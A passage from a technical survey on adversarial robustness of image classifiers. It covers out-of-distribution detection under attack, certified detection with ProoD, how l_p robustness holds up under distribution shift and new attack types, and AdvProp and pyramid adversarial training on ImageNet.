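| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2% | 58.6% | 97.1% | 57.3% |
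| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 46.0% | 88.7% | 47.9% |

Adversarial training made every detector much worse on the unaltered pictures. Song and colleagues tested six sets of outliers, and the false positive rate rose in 19 of the 24 comparisons. It fell in only one, from 76.5% to 73.1%, for the Mahalanobis detector on a set of internet photographs. Pictures of pure random noise should be very easy to reject. With Outlier Exposure, the standard network rejected all of them, but the adversarially trained one accepted over 90%.

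When Song and colleagues plotted the networks' internal features in two dimensions, CIFAR-10 images formed groups separate from the outliers in the standard network but overlapped with them in the adversarially trained one. Features that small perturbations can't change may be less specific to the ten classes. For example, a network may need fine texture to tell a dog from an unfamiliar animal of the same shape, but an attacker could erase that texture.

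Three of the four attacked rates for adversarially trained networks are lower than the rates for unaltered pictures, so the apparent improvement in the attacked columns doesn't show how these networks would do in the worst case. A true worst-case rate can't be lower, because the attacker could leave the picture alone. The rates are probably lower because Song and colleagues' attack tried both to get past the detector and to make the classifier choose a particular class. The results show that adversarial training makes it harder to do both at once. With ODIN and ImageNet pictures, the attack did both every time on the standard network and 20.0% of the time on the adversarially trained one.

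### The radius and the norm matter here too

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, tested smaller perturbations in the l_2 norm. They also introduced a method called RATIO, which combines adversarial training on the known classes with ACET on outliers:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i}L(y,x')\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{z}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z\|_2\le\epsilon_o}L(\text{uniform},z')\Big].$$

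The first loss trains the model to predict the right label throughout a ball around each ordinary picture. The second, weighted by λ, trains it to give all classes equal probability throughout a ball around each outlier. In each table cell, the first number is the clean AUC and the second is the adversarial AUC at an l_2 radius of 1, both averaged over several sets of outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
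| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.2% / 1.6% | 96.9% / 8.5% | 84.0% / 0.4% |
| Adversarial, l_2 radius 0.25 | 92.7% / 42.0% | 97.0% / 48.3% | 79.4% / 24.8% |
| Adversarial, l_2 radius 0.5 | 88.9% / 57.4% | 91.0% / 51.1% | 75.6% / 29.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.5% / 8.7% | 99.6% / 18.2% | 91.9% / 14.6% |
| RATIO, ordinary pictures at 0.25 | 95.0% / 84.3% | 99.9% / 97.5% | 86.9% / 54.5% |

Adversarial training lowered the clean AUC in five of six cases and raised it by 0.1 points in the other. The smaller radius did less harm, as with corrupted pictures, but here no radius produced a real gain. Other training details also matter. A published CIFAR-10 network with l_2 radius 0.5 had a clean AUC of 81.8%, about 7 points below Augustin and colleagues' network at that radius. They attribute the difference to their stronger data augmentation.

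On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at radius 0.5 reduced average confidence on outliers from 62.0% to 55.8%, but detection got worse. Lower confidence on outliers helps only if confidence on images from the known classes stays high.

Croce and colleagues made the widest comparison, using the l_∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench and outliers from CIFAR-100, SVHN and a collection of textures. These networks generally had a lower AUC than a standard network. Extra training data can improve detection by standard networks, but it did not similarly help the robust ones. The l_2-trained networks detected outliers about as well as standard ones, a slightly better result than Augustin and colleagues found. One l_2 network did better than the standard one, but it was a RATIO network, which had trained on outliers.

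Most of the l_∞ networks were also underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Their average calibration error was 21%, compared with 4% for the standard network. Dividing all logits by a suitable constant removes most of this error, but it hardly changes how pictures rank by confidence, so it is unlikely to improve the AUC much.

### The benefit under attack

The second numbers in Augustin and colleagues' table show that training only on altered pictures from the known classes also made networks much harder to attack with altered outliers. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial AUC rose from 1.6% to 57.4%. This is probably because a network whose output changes slowly around pictures of dogs and trucks tends to behave the same way around other pictures.

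Training on adversarially altered outliers can also make a network more robust to attacks on images from known classes. An ACET network trained on altered outliers and unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures kept 52.3% accuracy under attack at l_2 radius 0.5, while standard networks fell to 0%. RATIO, which trains on altered versions of both kinds of picture, had a higher adversarial AUC than ACET. On SVHN, where both used the same architecture, RATIO scored 97.5% and ACET 96.0%.

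An adversarial AUC of 57.4% is still close to guessing, but Augustin and colleagues' attack used a radius two to four times as large as the one used in adversarial training. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested a smaller radius in an appendix to *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. They took a CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench that keeps 58.5% accuracy under l_∞ attack at 8/255, and attacked its confidence on outliers at a radius of 0.01, about a third as large. With CIFAR-100 pictures as outliers, its AUC fell from 82.7% to 75.3%, while a standard network's fell from 90.0% to 0.7%.

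### Certified detection with a separate network

Meinke and colleagues' main aim was to keep GOOD's guarantee without its disadvantages. GOOD's networks are shallow, and although they match standard networks of the same design, deeper standard networks are more accurate. Their method, ProoD, splits the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that a picture belongs to the known classes at all. An ordinary classifier of any design gives the class probabilities p_k(x), and the final answer mixes them with equal probabilities:

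$$\hat p_k(x)=q(x)\,p_k(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

The final confidence can't exceed q(x) + (1 − q(x))/K, however confident the classifier is. If interval bounds prove that q stays below 0.2 throughout a ball, the confidence with ten classes stays below 28% there. The guarantee requires bounds only on the discriminator's single output, instead of on every pair of logits. Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator with these bounds on outliers and with the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures from the known classes. They then freeze it and train the classifier with Outlier Exposure on the combined output.

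A constant Δ, added to the discriminator's logit, controls the balance between clean detection and the guarantee. Training treats ordinary pictures and outliers as equally common, so without Δ the discriminator flags too many ordinary pictures as outliers for most uses. On CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues chose Δ = 3, which multiplies the odds that a picture is ordinary by about 20.

The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 networks with SVHN images as outliers, at an l_∞ radius of 0.01. It includes the RobustBench network, which was not trained on outliers.

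| Network | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| l_∞-robust classifier | 87.4% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 0% |
| l_∞-robust classifier with ProoD's discriminator | 87.4% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 17.9% |

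The l_∞-robust classifier has a higher adversarial AUC than any of the specialised methods, although it was not designed for detection. This is the most favourable result for Mangal and colleagues' claim in this area. However, the classifier's clean AUC is 3.8 points lower than the standard network's and its accuracy is 7.6 points lower, so it would appeal only to someone who expects attacks. Outlier Exposure or ProoD would be a better choice for handling unfamiliar pictures when no attacker is expected.

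The 84.0% is also an upper limit on the true worst case, and such figures have been far too high before. ATOM, another method that trains on altered outliers, had a reported adversarial AUC close to 100% at 8/255. When Meinke and colleagues attacked the same published networks at the much smaller radius of 0.01, the AUC fell to 14.4% for a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 outliers, and to 0.2% with the datasets reversed. Results for ACET also vary greatly from one training run to another, which may explain why it did so much better in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments than in this table. The l_∞-robust classifier's score is less likely to be inflated by a weak attack, since its robust accuracy has held up under RobustBench's standard set of attacks.

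A good AUC under attack doesn't guarantee a usable detector. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, ProoD wrongly accepts 9.1% of unaltered SVHN pictures, compared with 40.7% for the standard network, but it accepts all SVHN pictures under attack. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested gave useful guarantees on this measure.

ProoD does solve a related problem that l_p balls don't cover. If we multiply an image's pixel values by ever larger numbers, a ReLU network eventually behaves linearly, and its confidence almost always approaches 100%. Meinke and colleagues prevent this by forcing the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. Under a mild condition, the discriminator's output q then approaches zero as the pixel values grow, and the final confidence approaches 1/K.

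### Test sets that contain the known classes

Another weakness of detection measurements on ImageNet is that many of the "outliers" show objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of twelve common test sets, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | Share of pictures that show a known class |
| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
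| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some test sets for out-of-distribution detection mistakenly include objects from ImageNet classes. Sometimes a whole category overlaps, such as hayfields in Places, because "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases the error is a single picture, such as a zebra among the examples of striped textures. A network that confidently recognises the zebra is right, but the test counts this as a false positive. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the supposed false positives showed a known object. Removing the faulty pictures more than halved the false positive rate in some cases.

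These errors favour weaker classifiers. In one picture, a modern network recognised oranges behind a flying fox and lost credit, while an older ResNet-50 missed the oranges, predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the picture. Adversarial training at the usual radii lowers accuracy on ImageNet, so an adversarially trained network would probably miss more such objects and could look better at detection than it is. To avoid the problem, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO, a test set of 5,879 pictures in 64 unfamiliar classes, and checked each picture by hand for ImageNet objects.

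## Whether l_p robustness itself survives a change of data

In most tests, adversarially trained networks kept between a third and four fifths of their resistance to attack when the data changed, but they lost nearly all of it on wildlife photographs from new places. Adversarial training often either preserves robustness on shifted data or raises accuracy on it, but not both.

### Accuracy and robustness on shifted data

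OOD robust accuracy is the share of shifted test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. For a shifted distribution P, its exact value is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,F(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\,\big].$$

As with ordinary robust accuracy, attacks usually give only an upper bound.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), measured both quantities on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on three of the styles, tested them on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test style. The l_∞ radius was 2/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output when the input is perturbed.

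| Training | Clean, familiar styles | Robust, familiar styles | Clean, unseen style | Robust, unseen style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.7% | 1.6% | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| PGD and clean pictures | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| TRADES | 91.2% | 79.9% | 72.3% | 58.0% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen style by 4.9 points, so it didn't improve out-of-distribution robustness in the sense used in the earlier sections. But it raised robust accuracy on that style from almost zero to 56.7%.

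A network can also be more accurate than another on shifted data but less robust to l_p attacks on that data. A ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues trained to handle corrupted images has 80.3% accuracy on shifted versions of CIFAR-10, compared with 64.6% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training. Under an l_∞ attack at 8/255 on the same shifted data, the first network's accuracy falls to 0.0% and the PGD network's to 30.2%.

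A robustness guarantee on the original data carries over to shifted data only if the shift is small. Suppose a network is right everywhere within an l_∞ distance of 8/255 from each picture, and the shift changes no pixel value by more than 3/255. By the triangle inequality, the network is then right everywhere within 5/255 of the shifted picture. Most real shifts change at least one pixel value by 8/255 or more, so any robustness that remains must come from how the network generalises.

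### Unseen styles and places

Alhamoud and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more collections. With PGD training, robust accuracy fell from 58.8% to 47.1% on VLCS, which combines four sets of photographs, and from 52.3% to 34.0% on OfficeHome, which shows household and office objects in different styles. On TerraIncognita, which has pictures of wild animals from cameras in different places, it fell from 52.9% to 4.0%. Clean accuracy on TerraIncognita fell proportionally less, from 71.6% to 27.5%. They conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains, which fairly describes three of the four collections but not TerraIncognita.

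TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than PGD training on both the familiar and the unseen data in all four collections. On PACS, the difference on unseen data was 1.3 points, which is about the variation between training runs.

They also tested certified robustness on PACS, using randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture and averages the network's answers. If the top class gets an average probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, no perturbation with an l_2 length below

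$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the averaged answer. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. Nothing in the formula depends on where the picture came from, so a certificate is as valid for a sketch as for a photograph. What can change is the share of pictures for which the network is both right and decisive enough to get a large R.

That share remained substantial on unseen styles, both for pixel perturbations and for deformations such as rotation. A vision transformer did better than a ResNet-50 on both familiar and unseen styles. Visual similarity between the training and test styles did not predict the result. By the researchers' measure, photographs were the style least like the others, yet certified accuracy carried over to them best. This is weak evidence about similarity in general, because there were only four styles. Photographs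 may also be easy because the networks in such tests are usually pretrained on them.

Zou and Liu's *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (2023) found that methods designed to improve accuracy on unseen data don't give adversarial robustness on that data. Standard training and four such methods had average robust accuracies of 1.1% to 2.7% over five datasets. Adversarial training on all the available environments (the different sources or styles within a dataset) reached 53.2%.

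To explain when robustness carries over, Zou and Liu measure the distance between two distributions by how much the adversarial loss can differ between them:

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{h}\,\big|R^{\text{adv}}_P(h)-R^{\text{adv}}_Q(h)\big|.$$

Here h ranges over every network of the chosen design, and R^adv is the average loss under attack. They prove that a network's adversarial loss in a new environment is at most the sum of these parts:

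- its average adversarial loss on the training environments
- a weighted average of the distances between the training environments
- the distance from the new environment to the nearest mixture of the training environments
- terms for sampling error and the flexibility of the network.

Training can't reduce the distance to the new environment because no data from it are available. The second method, RDANN, instead learns features that are more alike across the training environments under attack. It averaged 53.3%, only 0.1 points more than plain adversarial training.

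The distance does seem to matter, though. Zou and Liu held out one angle at a time for testing, using MNIST digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. RDANN's robust accuracy was 95.3% and 95.6% on the two middle angles but 90.8% and 89.0% on the two extremes, which are further from the training angles on average.

### A comparison of 706 models

In *OODRobustBench*, the largest study of the question, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. The models included 396 trained on CIFAR-10 against l_∞ attacks at 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against l_2 attacks at 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet against l_∞ attacks at 4/255.

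The benchmark's 23 dataset shifts consist of the 15 common corruptions and eight natural shifts, four for each of the two datasets. The natural shifts include CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and CIFAR10-R, a set of drawings and other renditions that the researchers assembled. On shifted data, the attacker uses the same norm and radius as in training. Six further tests, which Li and colleagues call threat shifts, keep the original pictures and change the attack. The researchers used a fast attack called MM5, whose results on RobustBench models were within 0.2 points, on average, of those from the slower, standard AutoAttack.

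The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy. It also gives the predicted robust accuracy of a future model that is perfectly robust to the original attack on the original data.

| Training | Fall, new data | Predicted limit, new data | Fall, new attack | Predicted limit, new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ | 18 points | 66% | 18 points | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 20 points | 71% | 42 points | 35% |
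| ImageNet, l_∞ | 27 points | 43% | 22 points | 52% |

For the l_∞ models on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell most on CIFAR10-R (38 points), contrast changes (32) and fog (30). Adversarially trained models also do poorly on fog and contrast changes when the images are not attacked.

Li and colleagues predicted these limits by plotting each model's robust accuracy on the original data against its robust accuracy on shifted data, fitting a straight line, and extending it to 100%. For most dataset shifts, R² is above 0.9, which means that the line accounts for over 90% of the variation between models. A model's robustness on ordinary test pictures is therefore enough to estimate its robustness on many kinds of shifted ones. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of OOD robustness, and on CIFAR-10 the two had no clear relation.

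The limits are less certain than the fits. The best l_∞ model for CIFAR-10 in their table of leading methods has 70.7% robust accuracy, so the line has to be extended almost 30 points to reach 100%. The limits also depend on the scale. Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to log-odds, and on that scale every rising line reaches 100% on shifted data when accuracy on the original data reaches 100%. The limits are best read as a sign of how slowly OOD robustness has improved so far. On ImageNet, for example, ten more points of ordinary robustness have come with about one more point of robustness in fog.

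### Do more robust models lose more?

Li and colleagues report that more robust models lose more robustness under shift. This is partly because they measure the loss in percentage points, and a more robust model has more points to lose. The table compares the strongest and weakest CIFAR-10 models in their list of leading l_∞ methods. The OOD score is the mean of the results for new data and new attacks.

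| Model | Original robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | Fall in points | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest | 70.7% | 40.1% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Weakest | 43.3% | 25.0% | 18.3 | 42% |

The strongest and weakest models lose about the same share, and the strongest is still 15 points ahead after the shift. On new data alone, the strongest loses 37% and the weakest 42%. Choosing the more robust model therefore still makes sense, although part of its advantage disappears.

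Some models do much worse than the trend predicts. One is a network trained with HAT, a method designed to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Under Gaussian noise, its robust accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, from 60.9% to about 15%, compared with an average fall of 9 points.

HAT probably didn't cause the collapse, since this is the only one of the four HAT models on RobustBench that collapsed. Li and colleagues found similar collapses in every model they tested that used either of two augmentation methods, AutoAugment and IDBH, and suspect an image operation that only these two share. Ordinary accuracy tests can fail to detect the problem. Averaged over all dataset shifts, the HAT network has 69.4% clean accuracy, and a network with the same architecture but a different training method has 69.8%, yet the HAT network's robust accuracy is 3.1 points lower.

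### Why a tighter link is not a higher accuracy

Li and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes accuracy on corrupted but unattacked images easier to predict from clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, R² was close to 0 for standard models and 0.84 for adversarially trained ones.

R² measures how close the points lie to a line, not how high the line is. In a made-up example, three standard networks have clean accuracies of 90%, 92% and 94%, and accuracies in noise of 60%, 75% and 60%. The two accuracies have no linear relationship, so R² is 0. Three adversarially trained networks have clean accuracies of 80%, 82% and 84%, and accuracies in noise of 50%, 52% and 54%. Their R² is 1, but all three are less accurate in noise than any of the standard networks.

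Adversarial training raises accuracy in noise, and Li and colleagues think this is why the link is tighter. Noise harms standard networks badly and by very different amounts, and adversarial training reduces both the harm and the differences. The tighter link lets a developer choose between adversarially trained models using clean test pictures. The size of the effect is uncertain because Li and colleagues fitted their lines to raw percentages but took the R² values for standard models from an earlier study, which had transformed the accuracies before fitting.

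### When the attack changes

An attacker may use a different norm or radius from the one the defender trained against. In the study by Li and colleagues, robustness at the training radius predicted robustness at a larger radius or in another l_p norm fairly well, with R² above 0.7. It also predicted robustness to ReColor, an attack that changes the colours of an image. But for l_∞ models on CIFAR-10, it had almost no relation to robustness against StAdv, which shifts the positions of pixels, or LPA, which limits the change in LPIPS distance instead of pixel values.

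Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), prove a bound on how much worse a broader attack can be. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of a picture x that the defender trains against, and T(x) a larger set that contains it. Split the network into a feature extractor h and a classifier on top. The variation of h over T is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

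$$V(h,T)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

If the classifier magnifies distances by at most a factor σ_G, and the loss changes by at most ρ times the change in the classifier's output, then

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma_G\,V(h,T),$$

where L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses. The worst picture in S(x) and the worst in T(x) both belong to T(x), so their features differ by at most the greatest distance within that set. Multiplying by the two factors limits the difference in loss, and averaging over pictures gives the bound.

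The defender doesn't know T, so can't compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, with V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every network they consider. Reducing the variation over the known attack then lowers the bound for the unknown one. They prove that such a function exists for l_p attacks on linear feature extractors, provided the extractor doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. They have only measurements for deep networks. In 315 snapshots of ResNet-18s trained against l_∞ attacks at 8/255, doubling the radius raised the variation by a factor of at most 1.72. But when they added those l_∞ attacks to an l_2 attack at 0.5, the factor was as high as 16.12, which makes the bound much weaker. They acknowledge that their bounds can be loose.

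Their method, variation regularisation, adds the variation over S to the adversarial training loss. The table shows results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, the attacker can use either the training attack or the one named. "Any attack" also includes ReColor and an l_2 attack at radius 1.

| Training | Clean | Training attack | l_∞ at 12/255 | StAdv | Any attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
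| l_∞ at 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| l_∞ with regularisation | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| l_2 at 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| l_2 with regularisation | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The gains against StAdv are large, but an attacker who can choose the attack still succeeds on almost nine in ten images. The l_∞ network also loses 9.9 points of clean accuracy.

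That drawback also appears on shifted data. Li and colleagues compared a network trained with variation regularisation to a similar one with ordinary PGD training. On shifted CIFAR-10 data, the regularised network had about the same robust accuracy (31.8% versus 31.6%) but much lower clean accuracy (56.1% versus 68.1%). Against the six new attacks, it averaged 34.7%, compared with 26.5% for the PGD network. Hypersphere embedding did even better against new attacks, with 46.2% compared with 27.9% for PGD training on the same architecture, but it raised robust accuracy on shifted data by only 0.4 points. Improving robustness to new attacks and improving robustness on shifted data therefore seem to require different methods.

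Later work has not solved the problem. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to adapt a model to new kinds of attack over time, instead of relying on its original training to cover them. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from existing methods as limited, since new training objectives add little to ordinary adversarial training, and larger models and ensembles need too much computation.

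The same difficulty occurs with text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rank search results or score the answers of language models. Training against word swaps made them more robust to other word swaps, but neither this nor PGD training reliably protected them when an attacker inserted content into the text. In the models that score answers, training on inserted content improved robustness to word swaps more than PGD training did.

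## Adversarial training designed to improve accuracy on shifted data

Adversarial training can raise accuracy on both clean and shifted images when it is not designed to resist attacks. AdvProp and pyramid adversarial training do this on ImageNet by training on clean images alongside perturbed ones. They help distinguish between gains that come from small pixel changes and gains that need larger ones, but they are weak evidence that l_p robustness causes the gains, because neither method aims for it.

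### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial pictures

Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images improved accuracy on MNIST for Goodfellow and colleagues, but later attempts on ImageNet lowered it. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that batch normalisation caused the drop. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts each feature's average over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, the layer uses averages stored during training.

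Adversarial images produce different feature averages from clean ones. If a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, a batch normalization layer that receives equal numbers of both will store an average of 2. At test time, it will then subtract 2 instead of 1 from that feature for every clean image.

AdvProp, the method Xie and colleagues proposed, gives the network a main and an auxiliary set of batch-normalisation layers. Clean and adversarial pictures share all the other layers. Each training step works like this:

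1. Take a batch of clean pictures and attack the network with PGD while it uses the auxiliary layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean pictures with the main layers.
3. Compute the loss on the adversarial pictures with the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the network.

With θ for the shared weights and β for the normalisation layers, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,\beta_{\text{main}},x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\beta_{\text{aux}},x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

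After training, Xie and colleagues discarded the auxiliary layers and used only the main ones. They tried l_∞ radii from 1/255 to 4/255, with one to five PGD steps.

### What AdvProp gains on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues tested eight EfficientNets, a family of image networks ranging in size from B0, the smallest, to B7, the largest. The table compares three ways of training B7. Stylized-ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of paintings, which removes their original texture but keeps the shapes.

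| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 84.5% | 59.4 | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| Mixture, shared normalisation | 85.1% | 56.0 | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9 | 44.7% | 26.6% |

AdvProp improved the score of all eight networks on all three shifted test sets, although B3 gained only 0.1 points on ImageNet-A. It improved mCE, whereas ordinary adversarial training made it worse in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the method on a ResNet-50 and found similar gains. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on ImageNet, 6.0 on ImageNet-R and 4.2 on Stylized-ImageNet, and mCE fell by 6.5.

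Higher clean accuracy could explain most of the 7-point gain on ImageNet-A. B7's clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points, which would add at least 5.6 points on ImageNet-A at Taori and colleagues' rate of at least 8 points per point of clean accuracy.

The separate normalisation layers explain only part of the improvement. Training B7 on the mixture with shared layers gave about half of AdvProp's gain on ImageNet-C and over two thirds of its gain on Stylized-ImageNet. It also raised clean accuracy, which earlier researchers had found to fall. Xie and colleagues point out that those researchers used weaker networks and a radius of 16/255, four times theirs. The separate layers mattered much more with ResNets. At radius 4/255, the mixture with shared layers lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 3.2 points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

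The best radius depended on the size of the network. B0 reached 77.6% clean accuracy at 1/255 but 77.1% at 4/255, below the 77.3% it reached with standard training. B7 did best at the larger radius. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples.

Training on clean images helps preserve clean accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained B3 only on adversarial images with perturbations of 4/255, its clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% for standard training. Finishing the training on clean images recovered nearly all of this loss. With the same two-stage schedule, B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above standard training.

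### Whether an AdvProp network resists attacks

Xie and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so their results don't show how much l_p robustness AdvProp gives. There is reason to expect little, because the network sees adversarial pictures only when it uses the auxiliary layers, which Xie and colleagues remove after training. In its final form, the network has never trained on adversarial pictures. The shared weights may still provide some resistance, particularly at radii as small as 4/255.

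The l_p ball doesn't seem essential either. When Xie and colleagues ran the attack without projecting back into the ball, B7 reached 85.3%, about the same as with projection. However, the attack took only five steps of one brightness level each, so it still made only small changes to each pixel.

### Perturbing blocks as well as pixels

AdvProp doesn't apply directly to vision transformers, which have no batch normalisation. These networks divide an image into patches and learn how much each patch should draw on information from the others. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for vision transformers that also changes the perturbations.

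Their starting point was that large pixel-by-pixel perturbations can destroy the object in a picture, whereas a large change in brightness leaves it recognisable. They therefore let the attacker make large changes to whole blocks of pixels but only small changes to single pixels. The altered picture is

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}} m_s\,\delta_s\Big),\qquad \|\delta_s\|_\infty\le \tfrac{6}{255},$$

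where δ_s has one value per colour for each block of s × s pixels, and "clip" keeps the result within the normal brightness range. The multipliers m_s are 20, 10 and 1. The attacker can therefore move a 32 × 32 block by up to 120 brightness steps, a 16 × 16 block by up to 60, and a single pixel by up to 6.

Like AdvProp, the method adds the loss on altered images to the loss on clean ones. The table gives results for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, trained on ImageNet. The pixel version used an l_∞ radius of 4/255, and all three networks were trained with the same ordinary data augmentation.

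| Test set | Standard | With pixel perturbations | With pyramid perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 79.9% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 67.5% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| ObjectNet | 29.3% | 30.1% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 17.5% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 38.2% | 45.4% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.1% | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 11.0% | 18.3% | 19.1% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 52.5 | 47.7 | 45.0 |

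Pixel perturbations provided most of the gain on renditions, sketches and stylised pictures. On new photographs (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A), most of the gain appeared only with the larger block changes. Random perturbations of either kind had much smaller effects, so the gains depend on choosing perturbations that mislead the network.

We can roughly separate these gains from the effect of higher clean accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues also report four ViT-B/16 networks trained without any added perturbations, using different data augmentation. Among these, each extra point of clean accuracy came with about 1.2 points on ImageNetV2, 1.7 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Pyramid training raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points, which gives the following predictions:

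| Test set | Gain predicted from clean accuracy | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.2 points | 3.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.3 | 7.7 |

Four networks are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between the two kinds of shift is large. Pyramid training helps on new photographs mainly by making the network more accurate in general, but on drawings both it and pixel perturbations help far more than clean accuracy predicts. Pixel perturbations raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 7.2 points and clean accuracy by only 0.5. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' results on ImageNet-R and supports the idea that small perturbations make a network rely less on texture.

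### When the trade-off returns

The gain in clean accuracy depends on how training uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. Researchers usually leave dropout on for clean pictures and turn it off for adversarial ones. Herrmann and colleagues switched off the same units for both. Without this matching, the pyramid-trained network's clean accuracy fell to 79.4%, and its mCE rose to 54.7, worse than the standard network's, but its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose further, to 52.3%.

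Their explanation is that the full network then trains only on adversarial pictures, while clean pictures update randomly reduced versions of it. Testing uses the full network, which is therefore better adapted to adversarial pictures. Much like a network from ordinary adversarial training, it recognizes drawings better and photographs worse.

The effect also depends on the architecture. On MLP-Mixer, a network that combines information from patches without attention, adversarial training with pixel perturbations lowered clean accuracy from 78.3% to 77.2% and lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Training with pyramid perturbations improved results on every test set.

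Training on block changes may also help with low-frequency corruptions, which ordinary adversarial training handles poorly. A change to a whole block varies slowly across the picture, so it contains more low frequencies than a change to single pixels. When Herrmann and colleagues added filtered noise to test pictures, the pyramid-trained network was more robust to low-frequency noise than the pixel-trained one.

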